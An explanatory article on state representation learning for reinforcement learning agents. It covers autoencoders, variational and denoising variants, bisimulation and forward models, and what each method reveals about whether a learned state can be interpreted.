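# State representation learning and the interpretability of reinforcement learning agents

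## What is a learned state, and why might it make an agent easier to understand?

State representation learning methods use machine learning to turn the raw data an agent receives, such as camera images, into a short list of numbers that describe the agent's situation. Researchers developed them mainly for robotics and reinforcement learning, because an agent with a compact description of its situation tends to learn what to do faster. The description may also make the agent easier to understand. It is hard to understand a neural network that controls a robot from its many thousands of parameters, but a person can look at a plot of two or three numbers that follow the robot's position. However, the numbers may not actually follow the position, since nobody chooses their meanings by hand.

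### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Botteghi, Poel and Brune (2022) point out in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the reward grades the decision without indicating what a better one would have been. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

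In a simple example, a small wheeled robot moves around a walled arena with a camera on the ceiling. The robot has four actions: one step north, south, east or west. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a target on the floor and 0 at every other step. An assistant puts the target in a new place before each run. The robot cannot push the target or influence it in any other way, but the target still matters to the task. A screen in one corner flickers at random. The screen is a distractor because the camera records its changes, but it has no bearing on the task and the robot cannot affect it.

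The observation is the raw data the agent receives at one time step, here a camera image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. The true state is the set of variables that describe the environment. For this task, two coordinates for the robot and two for the target are enough. The pattern on the screen is also part of the environment, but it can be left out because it is irrelevant to the task. The agent receives only the image, not the coordinates.

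The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The transition function depends only on the current state and action, so once the current state is known, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. This is called the Markov property. The robot's position has this property as long as the robot stops completely after each step. If the robot coasted after each push, its position would not be enough, because a robot rolling east and a robot standing still could occupy the same spot and end up in different places after the same action. Adding velocity to the state would restore the Markov property.

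A true state can be Markovian while the observations are not. A single photograph shows where a coasting robot is but not how fast it is moving. Such a problem is called a partially observable MDP, and Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common remedies. Frame stacking, which is routine for agents playing Atari games, gives the agent the last few observations together. A recurrent neural network instead carries a memory from one time step to the next. In an easier special case, the block MDP, every observation belongs to exactly one true state. The robot that moves in clean steps under an unobstructed camera is an example, so one image at a time is enough. Botteghi and colleagues caution that even when a noisy, high-dimensional image contains all the relevant information, extracting it remains a challenge.

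### Learning a state without seeing it

Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *State Representation Learning for Control*, give the definition that most later work starts from. The task is to learn a mapping $\phi$ from the history of observations to a current state,

$$s_t = \phi(o_{1:t}),$$

where $s_t$ is a vector of $K$ numbers with characteristics similar to those of the true state, and where the learning procedure makes no use of the true state. The mapping may also take past actions and rewards as inputs. Its output $s_t$ is the learned state, or embedding, and the network that computes it is the encoder. In the arena, an ideal encoder would take in 12,288 numbers and return four.

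The hardest requirement in the definition is that the encoder must learn without access to the true state. An engineer who had a table of images with the matching coordinates could train the encoder by ordinary regression, and each output would have a known meaning, such as the robot's east-west position or the target's. Botteghi and colleagues rule this out because real systems rarely supply such a table. Sensors give indirect, noisy measurements rather than the state variables themselves. Training therefore relies on substitute objectives, in the hope that an encoder that does well on them will have learned something like the true state. Lesort and colleagues call these approaches unsupervised or self-supervised. The learned state is harder to interpret as a result, because training doesn't label what each number represents.

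Lesort and colleagues require only that the learned state have far fewer dimensions than the observation, and its size varies widely across the systems they reviewed. Jonschkowski and Brock, working with slot cars and a mobile robot, compressed images of 768 numbers into a learned state of two. Finn and her co-workers went from 172,800 numbers to 32 for robot manipulation, and Duan went from 230,400 to 512 for a robot that poked a cube around. Even after such a drastic compression, 512 numbers are too many for a person to read at a glance. The learned state is also often larger than the problem seems to need, such as six dimensions for an arm with two joints. Extra dimensions make the substitute objective easier to satisfy, so a procedure that picked the size automatically by that objective would tend to pick too large a one. In most of the systems reviewed, researchers chose the size by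 trial and error.

An agent with an encoder has two parts. The encoder turns the observation into a learned state, and the policy turns the learned state into an action. Echchahed and Castro contrast this with end-to-end training, in which a single network maps the image straight to an action. They give the example of a self-driving car in a busy city. The camera image shows the colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road, but the car needs the positions and velocities of other vehicles, the state of the traffic lights, and the movements of pedestrians. A good encoder keeps what the car needs and drops details like building colour and tree type, so a policy built on it has a better chance of working in a new city. Some designers train the encoder before reinforcement learning begins, and others train it at the same time as the policy. If the encoder is trained beforehand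 and then held fixed, people can inspect it before the agent has learned any behaviour.

### Four ways to train an encoder

Lesort and colleagues sort the substitute objectives into four families. Each produces an error, and training adjusts the encoder's parameters step by step to reduce it.

| Family | What goes in | What the model predicts | Where the error arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | The current observation | The same observation, rebuilt from the learned state | Between the original image and the rebuilt one, usually pixel by pixel |
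| Forward model | The current learned state and the action | The next learned state | Between the predicted next state and the state that the encoder computes from the next observation |
| Inverse model | Two consecutive learned states | The action that led from the first to the second | Between the predicted action and the actual one |
| Prior-knowledge loss | Several learned states, sometimes with actions and rewards | Nothing | In the learned states themselves, to the degree that they violate an assumption about the world, such as that states change slowly |

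In the first three families, the encoder trains alongside a second network, either a decoder that rebuilds the image or a predictor of states or actions, which serves mainly to produce the error. A policy that acts directly on the learned state needs only the encoder, so the designer can discard the second network after training unless it has another use. The fourth family needs no second network because its loss is a formula applied directly to a batch of learned states.

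The last column of the table matters most for what ends up in the learned state. An autoencoder's error counts every pixel, so an encoder that leaves out the flickering screen has a higher error. Botteghi and colleagues call this the major flaw of reconstruction, because the loss does not distinguish features that matter for control from features that do not. An inverse model's error counts only the robot's actions, and in the arena neither the screen nor the target helps infer whether the robot has just moved north or east. The two methods can therefore learn quite different states from the same robot, camera and images.

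Four is not a sacred number. Lesort and colleagues also describe encoders trained to predict rewards and encoders that come out of adversarial training, in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Many systems add several objectives together. Botteghi and colleagues put forward, inverse and reward models under one heading, since each describes a piece of the MDP, and they give a heading of its own to contrastive learning, which makes the learned states of related observations similar and those of unrelated observations different. Echchahed and Castro, who concentrate on agents that learn online and choose actions without planning through a model, have six classes:

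- metric-based methods, which shape the distances between learned states to reflect the task
- auxiliary tasks, meaning extra predictions made alongside the main task
- data augmentation, in which the training images undergo shifts or colour changes that the encoder should learn to ignore
- contrastive methods
- non-contrastive methods, which only pull similar observations together
- attention-based methods.

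Their description of auxiliary tasks covers autoencoders, forward models and inverse models whenever these train alongside the policy. The newer scheme therefore groups together methods that the older one separated, though it divides the most active areas of recent work more finely. The older scheme is more useful for asking what a person can find out from a learned state, because each of its families ties the state to a different thing: the image, the next state, the action, or an assumption that a person wrote down.

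### What it means to interpret a learned state

Lesort and colleagues define interpretability in state representation learning as a person's ability to link a change in the representation to a change in the environment, and to know why the representation was sensitive to that change. A person can do the first without the second.

An experimenter in the arena could establish the first half by hand. She moves the robot a little to the east, changes nothing else, and compares the learned state before and after. If only the first number rises, and this happens from every starting point, she has linked changes in that number to eastward movement. She could also work in the opposite direction, picking points along the first dimension of the learned state and looking up the images that the encoder places there. The S-RL Toolbox, a software package by Raffin and co-workers, supports this kind of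 inspection. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) describe how the user samples points from the space of learned states and views each one next to its observation, which makes it easier to see whether the space is smooth.

To explain why a learned state tracks something, the experimenter needs to know how the encoder was trained, because identical plots can have different explanations under different losses. Suppose the learned state has a fifth number that jumps whenever a screen in the robot's view flickers. If the encoder comes from an autoencoder, the number tracks the flicker because the screen fills part of the image that the autoencoder has to rebuild. If the encoder comes from an inverse model, that explanation doesn't apply, and the screen carries no information about the robot's actions. The experimenter would then look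 for an accident in the data, such as a screen that happened to flicker in time with the motors.

A state that a person can interpret in this sense may still be a poor one. The fifth number, for example, is perfectly interpretable but of no use to the policy. Lesort and colleagues list four criteria for a good state representation, taken from an earlier review by Böhmer and co-workers: it is Markovian, it represents the value of the current situation well enough to improve the policy, it generalises to unseen states with similar futures, and it has few dimensions. None of these criteria requires that a person can interpret the state, so a learned state in which every number blends the robot's coordinates with the target's could meet all four and still baffle the experimenter. Lesort and colleagues add that the criteria cannot serve as a training objective and can only be checked afterwards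 through the agent's performance, and that many different representations can satisfy them for the same problem.

Lesort and colleagues argue that learned states should be easier to interpret because they have fewer dimensions, and people find high-dimensional results harder to interpret. They add that state representation learning ties the remaining dimensions to the agent's control over its surroundings, and that it may separate the factors of variation so that each number follows one of them, a property known as disentanglement. Botteghi and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits on similar grounds, noting that people can often plot learned states in two or three dimensions. Echchahed and Castro say that sparsity also helps, because when only a few features are active at any one time, it is easier to tell which ones drive a decision.

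This argument is based on reasoning about how the methods work, and the 2018 survey says only that the benefit "could be" high. Heuillet and colleagues make the same claim two years later in nearly the same sentence, citing the earlier survey. Díaz-Rodríguez is an author of both, so the two amount to one opinion. The user studies described in the later survey tested other techniques, including causal explanations of game-playing agents and highlight videos from the arcade game Frogger. The argument is also stronger for some environments than for others. An arm's position is a natural thing to represent with a number, but Lesort and colleagues concede that for a complicated scene in an Atari game, it is much less clear what the dimensions should be or how anyone would judge them.

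Interpreting the learned state is also a different task from explaining an action. The definition covers how the encoder turns the environment into a representation, but why a robot turned west depends on the policy as well. Two robots could have the same encoder, with one trained to reach the target and the other trained to keep away from it. In any given situation their learned states would be identical, but they would drive in opposite directions. An observer can see from a readable state what information the policy had, but not how the policy used it. Lesort and colleagues pass over this gap rather quickly when they go from their definition to the hope of better understanding "the decisions made by algorithms".

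### Where surveys of explainable reinforcement learning place it

Surveys of explanation methods disagree about how to classify representation learning. Heuillet and colleagues distinguish transparent algorithms, which are understandable by themselves, as a decision tree is, from post-hoc methods, which analyse an agent after training. Saliency maps, for instance, are post-hoc methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the agent's output. The survey places representation learning in the transparent group, along with algorithms that learn an explanation together with the policy and hierarchical algorithms that break a task into sub-goals a person can follow.

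Their own text gives reason to doubt this placement. They write that the standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms are not transparent by nature, and they give PPO, a widely used method for training policies, as one example. Yet in their summary of the literature, the entry for state representation learning is a set of robot grasping and navigation experiments by Raffin and co-workers that used PPO to train the policy. The encoder is also a neural network, so a person can read only the short vector that passes from one opaque network to the other. They list the form of the explanation as a state plot with an image slider, and its audience as experts. Drawing and interpreting that plot takes much more work than following the branches of a decision tree.

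Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the field has no agreed classification and sorts more than 250 papers by what each method explains and how. A method can explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. The survey places state representation learning under the whole policy, in a branch for methods that make the MDP itself readable to humans. Within that branch it belongs to the surrogate models, because it replaces an unreadable part of the MDP, the raw observation, with a readable one, the learned state. The survey counts eight works on transforming states, compared with 88 in which a decision tree, a set of rules or another readable form serves as the policy or as a substitute for it. The survey includes the branch because a readable MDP lets the user understand what information the agent has, which actions it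 can take and how its environment behaves.

The two surveys disagree about where state representation learning falls in the older distinction between transparent and post-hoc methods. Saulières counts an MDP that is readable by design as intrinsically interpretable, and methods that transform an MDP into a readable one as post-hoc. State representation learning is a transformation, so this puts it in the category that Heuillet and colleagues reserve for methods such as saliency maps. Neither label fits well. "Transparent" overstates what a person can see, for the reasons above, and "post-hoc" suggests an analysis done after the agent has finished learning, when in many systems the encoder comes first and the policy depends on it from its first training step. Saulières also defines a state transformation as a mapping into a form that improves interpretability, so an encoder with a short output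 qualifies only if people can read that output, which has to be checked for each encoder.

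## What does an autoencoder keep from an image, and what can its reconstructions show?

Autoencoders are the easiest of the four families to inspect, because a person can compare the original image with its reconstruction and see what the autoencoder kept. However, the training error is measured pixel by pixel, so it gives more weight to large objects, which may not be the ones the agent needs.

### From an image to a learned state and back

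In the arena, a training step starts with a camera image $o_t$. The encoder computes the learned state $s_t = \phi(o_t)$. The decoder receives $s_t$ and nothing else, and it outputs an image $\hat{o}_t$ of the same size as the original. The reconstruction loss is usually the squared difference between the two, summed over every pixel $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}} = \sum_i \left(o_{t,i} - \hat{o}_{t,i}\right)^2$$

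Training on this loss is useful only if the learned state is small. If the state had as many numbers as the image, the encoder and decoder could simply copy the image, with no error and no compression. With only four numbers, the two networks have to use regularities in the images. The walls never move, so the decoder can store them in its parameters. The robot looks the same wherever it stands, so two coordinates are enough to redraw it. The short vector between the two networks is called the bottleneck.

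Training can also settle on a poor solution. Lesort and colleagues warn that the decoder may output something close to the average of all the training images, which keeps the squared error fairly low without using the learned state. In the arena, this average would show sharp walls, a faint smear where the robot has been, and almost no trace of the target.

The denoising autoencoder, one response to this problem, adds noise to the image before encoding it but still measures the error against the clean original. Copying pixel values would also copy the noise, so the networks have to use the structure of the scene to remove it. Lesort and colleagues present this as protection against the average image. The protection must be indirect, because an average image has the same error against the clean originals whether or not the input is noisy.

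In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a range of plausible states instead of a single one. For each dimension $k$ it gives a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution, written $q(s \mid o)$. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q(s \mid o)}\left[-\log p(o \mid s)\right] + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(s \mid o) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

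The first term is the reconstruction error. If the decoder treats pixel errors as Gaussian with a fixed spread, it is the squared error again, apart from a scale factor and a constant. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. For a Gaussian encoder with independent dimensions it equals

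$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - \ln \sigma_k^2 - 1\right)$$

This term penalizes the encoder for passing information about the image to the decoder. A dimension that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the loss, but it also gives the decoder no information about the image. A dimension that encodes the robot's position with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.9, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that.

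The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The original variational autoencoder has $\beta = 1$, and versions with a larger weight are called beta-VAEs. A larger $\beta$ makes the encoder use fewer dimensions, or use them less precisely, and the reconstructions become blurrier. Designers accept this because the penalty also discourages dimensions that vary together, since the dimensions of a standard normal distribution are independent. They hope each dimension will then follow one factor, such as the robot's east-west position. Lesort and colleagues caution that independent dimensions may not be enough to separate the factors, and no unsupervised loss can guarantee the separation without further assumptions.

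There is little evidence on whether denoising or variational autoencoders suit control better. Lesort and colleagues describe a comparison by van Hoof and co-workers on a simulated pendulum and a real robot with touch sensors, in which agents with denoising encoders usually collected less reward than agents with variational ones. Both kinds of encoder were also trained to predict future observations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reconstruction losses.

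### Early control systems

Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, trained an autoencoder on a problem much like the arena. An agent moved through a small walled room towards a goal area and received only a noisy image of 30 by 30 pixels. The autoencoder's bottleneck had two numbers. They divided the room into 36 tiles and plotted the learned states, with one colour for each tile. Images from the same tile formed clear clusters with almost no overlap between tiles. Principal component analysis, a standard method of linear compression, produced much more overlap when it was also limited to two numbers.

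They then trained a separate classifier to identify the tile from the two numbers. It was wrong on 19.9% of the test images, compared with 60.4% for principal component analysis, and fewer than 1% of its mistakes were off by more than one tile. A second encoder used convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Trained on 775 images, it reconstructed images slightly less accurately than the first encoder did with 3,100 (an error of 7.8 against 7.3), but the classifier was wrong less often (17.3%). These differences are small, but they show that an encoder can reconstruct images better and still produce a state from which the tile is harder to identify.

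The learned state was good enough for control. With a reward of -1 for each step outside the goal, the best policy averaged -5.42, within half a step of the optimum. When Lange and Riedmiller displayed the room on a monitor and filmed it with a real camera, the best policy averaged -5.53. For tasks where velocity matters, they suggested giving the policy both the previous and current learned states, or the difference between them.

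In 2012, Mattner, Lange and Riedmiller worked on balancing a real swinging pole, a task in which velocity matters. According to Lesort and colleagues, a simple autoencoder compressed raw camera images of the pole into two numbers, and a controller then learned to balance the pole from this encoding. Two numbers suit an angle because the pole's orientations form a circle, and a single number would have to jump somewhere in each full turn.

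The autoencoders in these systems could put any meaning into any number. Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, restricted this freedom so that the learned state consists of positions in the image. Their encoder has three convolutional layers, and the last one produces 16 maps. Each map $c$ contains an activation $a_{cij}$ for every position $(i, j)$, which is high where the image contains the pattern that the map detects. A softmax turns the activations into weights that add up to 1, and the encoder outputs the weighted average position:

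$$w_{cij} = \frac{e^{a_{cij}/\alpha}}{\sum_{i'j'} e^{a_{ci'j'}/\alpha}}, \qquad f_c = \left(\sum_{i,j} i \, w_{cij}, \; \sum_{i,j} j \, w_{cij}\right)$$

The temperature $\alpha$, which training also adjusts, controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the strongest activation. Each map yields one feature point with two coordinates, so the learned state has 32 numbers from 16 points. The decoder is a single linear layer that reconstructs a small grey version of the image. An extra penalty discourages sudden changes in the feature points' speed.

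The robot first attempted each task without using its camera for control, while collecting about 5,000 images to train the autoencoder. A controller then learned the task from the feature points, their velocities, and the robot's joint readings. These two stages took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time for each controller. With vision, the robot dropped a bag from a spoon into a bowl in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 without it, and scooped a bag of rice with a spatula in 9 of 10, compared with 0 of 10. It hung a loop of rope on a hook in 60 of 70 attempts with vision and 7 of 70 without, in tests that included hook positions not used in training.

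Feature points are easier to interpret because they can be drawn directly on the camera image. Each pair of numbers is a position in the image by design, so a person only has to watch which object the point follows. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that because every map always outputs exactly one point, it can't represent an object that is hidden from view or two objects that look the same.

Their most useful result for judging reconstructions comes from the robot's simplest task, sliding a toy block 30 cm across a table.

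| What the controller received, besides joint readings | Reconstruction loss | Average final distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 4.6 cm |
| Ten numbers from an autoencoder modelled on earlier work by Lange and co-workers | 7.23 | 8.4 cm |
| 32 numbers from a conventional convolutional autoencoder | 5.29 | 24.3 cm (unstable) |
| All feature points | 6.01 | 30.0 cm (unstable) |
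| Selected feature points | 6.01 | 0.9 cm |

The autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction loss gave a far worse controller than no camera at all. The last two rows use the same encoder, so reconstruction loss could not distinguish them. They differ in a selection step. Finn and colleagues showed the robot its goal for two seconds and kept only the feature points that stayed clearly visible throughout, which left 3 of the 16 points in the rice task. They explain that the autoencoder assigns some points to changes in lighting and camera exposure because this improves the reconstruction, and that these noisy points make control difficult. The controller relied on states changing roughly linearly, so another learning algorithm might have worked better with the rejected states.

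### How to read a reconstruction

A correct reconstruction can be strong evidence of what the learned state contains, because the decoder receives only that state. If the experimenter puts the target in places that never occurred in training and each reconstruction shows it in the right spot, the learned state must contain the target's position. Correctly reconstructed walls don't provide the same evidence, because they are identical in every image and the decoder could reproduce them from its weights even if the learned state were empty.

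If a target is missing from the reconstruction, the encoder may have dropped it, or the state may contain its position in a form that the decoder never learned to draw. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could train a probe, a small model that predicts the target's coordinates from the learned state, as Lange and Riedmiller did with their tiles. The choice of decoder also limits what a reconstruction can show. Finn and colleagues' decoder produces grey images, so they can't show whether the learned state records an object's colour.

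A reconstruction shows what the whole vector contains, but not which number does what. For that, a person can use a latent traversal, which works as follows:

1. Encode one image to get its learned state.
2. Choose one dimension and change it in small steps, leaving the others fixed.
3. Decode the state at each step and line up the resulting images.

A traversal varies one dimension of the learned state, holds the others fixed, and decodes the results into a row of images. If only the robot moves across the row, sliding from west to east, the decoder uses that dimension for the robot's east-west position. If the robot moves diagonally while the target drifts the other way, the dimension mixes several factors. If every image looks the same, the decoder isn't using the dimension. Traversals suit variational autoencoders best, because the penalty keeps the learned states near a standard normal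 distribution, so most of the useful values lie between about -3 and 3. A plain autoencoder may leave gaps between the states it uses, and a traversal through a gap can produce images that match no real situation.

A traversal tests only the decoder. A number in the learned state might move the robot in the decoded images but also depend, in the encoder, on something the decoder draws too faintly to notice. Testing the encoder therefore still requires moving the real robot and comparing the learned states.

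### Why a small target can disappear

We can calculate what the loss rewards in the arena. In a 64-by-64 image, which has 4,096 pixels, a 3-by-3 target covers 9 pixels (0.22%) and a 16-by-16 screen covers 256 (6.25%). We assume that the floor is black (0), the target is white (1), and the whole screen flashes at random between black and white, so that the target and the screen have the same contrast.

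If the learned state omits the target, the decoder's best prediction is an almost black floor, which is off by about 1 at nine pixels, for a squared error of about 9. If the state omits the screen, the best prediction is mid-grey, which is off by 0.5 at 256 pixels, for a squared error of 256 × 0.25 = 64. Omitting the screen therefore produces about seven times as much error as omitting the target. If the decoder predicted the wrong screen colour, the ratio would be 28. Colour images triple both errors, so the ratio stays the same.

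The screen also takes fewer numbers to store than the target, since one number can encode whether it is black or white, while the target needs two coordinates. Suppose the robot covers 36 pixels, so omitting it adds about 36 to the error. The task requires exactly four numbers, two for the robot and two for the target. A four-number encoder that stored this ideal state would have an error of 64 from omitting the screen. If it stored the screen and the robot instead, its error would be at most 9, with one number to spare. The loss is therefore lower for a state from which the policy can't find the target, even though the bottleneck is large enough for the task.

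With a fifth number, everything would fit. A variational autoencoder could still drop the target, because each dimension it uses adds to the loss. Suppose the reconstruction term is the summed squared error and each dimension adds $\beta$ times the 2.9 from the earlier example. Storing the target in two dimensions then adds 5.9 times $\beta$ to the loss and reduces the reconstruction error by 9, so it lowers the total loss only while $\beta$ is below about 1.5. For the screen, the limit is about 22. The exact values depend on how precisely the encoder stores each position, but a designer who raises $\beta$ to make the state more readable may lose the target long before the screen.

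Not every distractor does this much damage. If each of the 256 screen pixels flickered independently, one number could describe only about one pixel and reduce the reconstruction error by 0.25. Storing the target reduces the error by 4.5 per number, so the encoder would do better to store the target and ignore the flicker. This fits Lange and Riedmiller's finding that random noise on every pixel left the clusters intact. The harmful distractors are large and can be described with a few numbers, as clouds, shadows and passing cars can. According to Lesort and colleagues, a model that only reconstructs the current image works if everything that varies belongs to the state, or if the relevant features are very prominent.

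### Experiments with moving backgrounds

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) tested this on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk. Each task had three versions, with the robot in front of a plain background, coloured circles drifting predictably, or real video clips. The robot and the reward were the same in all three, so a good policy for one version was also good for the others.

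Their own method, deep bisimulation for control, has no decoder. It takes two images at a time and trains the encoder so that the distance between their learned states matches how differently the two situations will turn out:

$$\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert_1 \approx |r_i - r_j| + \gamma \, W_2\left(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s_i, a_i), \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s_j, a_j)\right)$$

The first term on the right is the difference in reward. The second is the distance $W_2$ between the predicted distributions of the next learned state, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Pixels do not appear in the formula. Two arena images with the same robot and target positions but different screens lead to the same rewards now and later, so their learned states should coincide after the same action.

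One of the comparison methods had the same architecture but used a reconstruction loss instead of the bisimulation loss, which isolates the effect of the loss. Another was SLAC, a strong method at the time that also relied on reconstruction. SLAC generally performed best on plain backgrounds, so reconstruction does no harm when nearly everything that changes in the image matters to the task. With the drifting circles, the other methods began to perform worse while the bisimulation method held steady, and with real video the bisimulation method did substantially better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues report these results as learning curves, averaged over ten training runs each, and give no table of scores from which to quantify the gap.

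They also plotted the encoder's 50-number states with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. They picked pairs of images that showed the robot in nearly the same posture against different backgrounds. The bisimulation encoder placed the two images of a pair close together, while a variational autoencoder placed them far apart. The pairs are chosen examples, so the plot illustrates this difference but does not measure it. Echchahed and Castro describe the bisimulation encoder's arrangement as a mark of a good representation, in which nearby states have similar value for the task even when the images look very different.

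Averaging the original images for ten neighbouring points in the bisimulation plot produced a sharp robot against a blurred background, so the neighbours shared a posture but not a background. This method lets a person see what an encoder has kept even when there is no decoder to reconstruct images.

The same group built a more realistic test in a driving simulator, where the car had to get as far as possible along a motorway among 20 other vehicles, using images from five cameras. The reconstruction method again performed poorly. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no separate representation loss did surprisingly well, so on this task adding a reconstruction loss seems to have been worse than adding no representation loss. The bisimulation agent covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for the standard algorithm. The evidence is weaker than for the control tasks because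 the learning curves come from only three runs per method and the table of driving results omits the reconstruction method.

### Changing what the loss counts

A designer who wants to keep the decoder and its pictures can change how much each pixel counts in the loss. Masking the screen would remove its 256 pixels from the loss, so storing them would no longer reduce the error. Alternatively, multiplying the error at the target's pixels by about seven would make omitting the target raise the loss as much as omitting the screen. Both remedies require knowing where the objects are. The screen is fixed and therefore easy to mask, but the target moves between runs. Weighting its pixels requires knowing its position in every training image, which is information that state representation learning is supposed to do without.

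Masked autoencoders hide patches of the input and train the network to fill them in, which is a form of denoising. If the loss counts all hidden pixels equally, a large moving background still contributes more to it than a small object does, as in an ordinary autoencoder.

Object-centred encoders give each object its own group of numbers, which should make the state easier to read. Feature points are a simple step in this direction, since each point follows one visual pattern. But separating the objects doesn't show which ones matter, and such an encoder could give one group of numbers to the screen and another to the robot. Finn and colleagues needed information about the task, in the form of goal images, to decide which points to keep.

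An encoder trained on rewards instead of reconstruction learns what matters for its training task, which can limit its reuse. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on walking and then reused it, unchanged, to teach the same simulated body to stand and to run. This worked because those rewards depend on the same features of the body. They point out that the encoder would not help a robot pick up objects, because objects do not affect a reward for walking and the encoder would have learned to ignore them. An autoencoder is not trained on rewards, so its learned state may still include objects that a new task involves, provided they are large enough in the image.

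## What does a forward model reveal about state transitions?

An autoencoder can train on camera images in any order, because its loss compares each image only with its own reconstruction. A forward model trains on transitions (an image, the action that followed and the next image), so it can show how the learned state changes and what each action does to it. However, the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target, so training can reduce the error by removing whatever is hard to predict from the state. In the extreme case, the state keeps no information about the image.

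### Encode, then predict

In the arena, a training step takes two consecutive images, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and the action $a_t$ between them. The encoder computes the learned state for both images. A second network, the transition model $f$, receives the first state and the action and predicts the second state. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the encoded next image:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\phi(o_t), a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - \phi(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

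Lesort and colleagues point out that the error for $s_t$ can't be computed directly, because the true state is unknown. Instead, the error is computed on the predicted next state, and training passes it back through the transition model to the encoder. The model needs the action as an input because one state can lead to several next states. Only one system in their review, by Goroshin and co-workers, didn't use actions. It predicted the next state from several past states, assuming that the next transition can be inferred from the last one.

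Storing the flickering screen, which helps an autoencoder reconstruct its input, adds to a forward model's loss. Suppose one number in the learned state records the screen as -1 or 1. Its next value is equally likely to be either, whatever its current value, so the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1 at every step. Leaving the screen out of the state removes that error. Storing a screen that played a short looping animation would add no error, because the next frame follows from the current one.

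Lesort and colleagues conclude that forward models can learn the factors an agent controls, because a model has to capture the controlled object to predict the next state. The loss requires the learned state to have the Markov property, but does not by itself require the state to include the controlled object. An encoder that stored only the target's position and left out the robot would have zero error, because the target does not move during a run.

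Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, write this requirement as a condition on the encoder, where $h_t$ is the full history of observations and actions:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

An experimenter can test whether the learned state contains enough information to predict the next state by training two predictors, one on the current learned state and action and one that also receives earlier images. If the second is clearly more accurate, the learned state is missing something. For a coasting robot encoded from single images, the second predictor should be more accurate because the earlier images reveal the robot's speed.

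Ni and colleagues also show that a squared-error loss captures only the average next state. If the robot's wheels slip on half of its eastward steps, the prediction with the lowest loss is half a step east, where the robot never stops. A transition model that outputs a probability distribution can represent both outcomes.

### Reading a linear transition model

Many designers restrict the transition model to a linear formula, with matrices that are either fixed in advance or learned:

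$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = W s_t + U a_t + V$$

The terms $W s_t + V$ describe what happens without any action, which we can call drift, and $U$ describes what the action adds. Suppose the robot coasts along an east-west line, and the learned state happens to consist of its position and velocity. The robot loses 10% of its velocity at each step, and a push east ($a = 1$) or west ($a = -1$) changes the velocity by 0.5. An accurate model would then have

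$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A person can read the physics from these numbers. The first row of $W$ adds the velocity to the position, and the 0.9 in the second row represents friction. The zero in $U$ means a push has no immediate effect on the position. If the floor sloped, the second entry of $V$ would be the velocity gained at each step.

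Both $W$ and $U$ are needed to work out what the agent can affect, because a zero row in $U$ only rules out an immediate effect. The robot's position has a zero row in $U$ but responds to a push one step later, through $W$. The target would also have a zero row in $U$, but the agent cannot influence it because $W$ would not connect it to any other dimension. Training could also produce a state that mixes position and velocity. The entries of $W$ and $U$ would then be mixed too, but the eigenvalues of $W$ (here 1 and 0.9) would stay the same.

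One pair of matrices can't describe transitions across the whole arena. A push north moves the robot when it is in the middle of the floor but not when it is against the north wall, so $U$ should depend on the robot's position.

### Embed to Control

*Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015) lets the matrices change from state to state. Its encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder. A third network takes the learned state and outputs $W$, $U$ and $V$ for that state, so the transitions are linear only in a small neighbourhood around it. Watter and colleagues chose this form because standard control algorithms plan well with locally linear dynamics.

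The loss has four parts: the error in reconstructing the current image, the error in reconstructing the next image from the predicted state, the usual penalty of a variational autoencoder, and a term that keeps the predicted state close to the encoding of the next image. Watter and colleagues explain that without the last term, the model can predict a state that decodes into the correct next image but that the encoder would never produce for any image. The transition model has no training data for such states, so the next prediction fails, and the errors grow over a longer plan.

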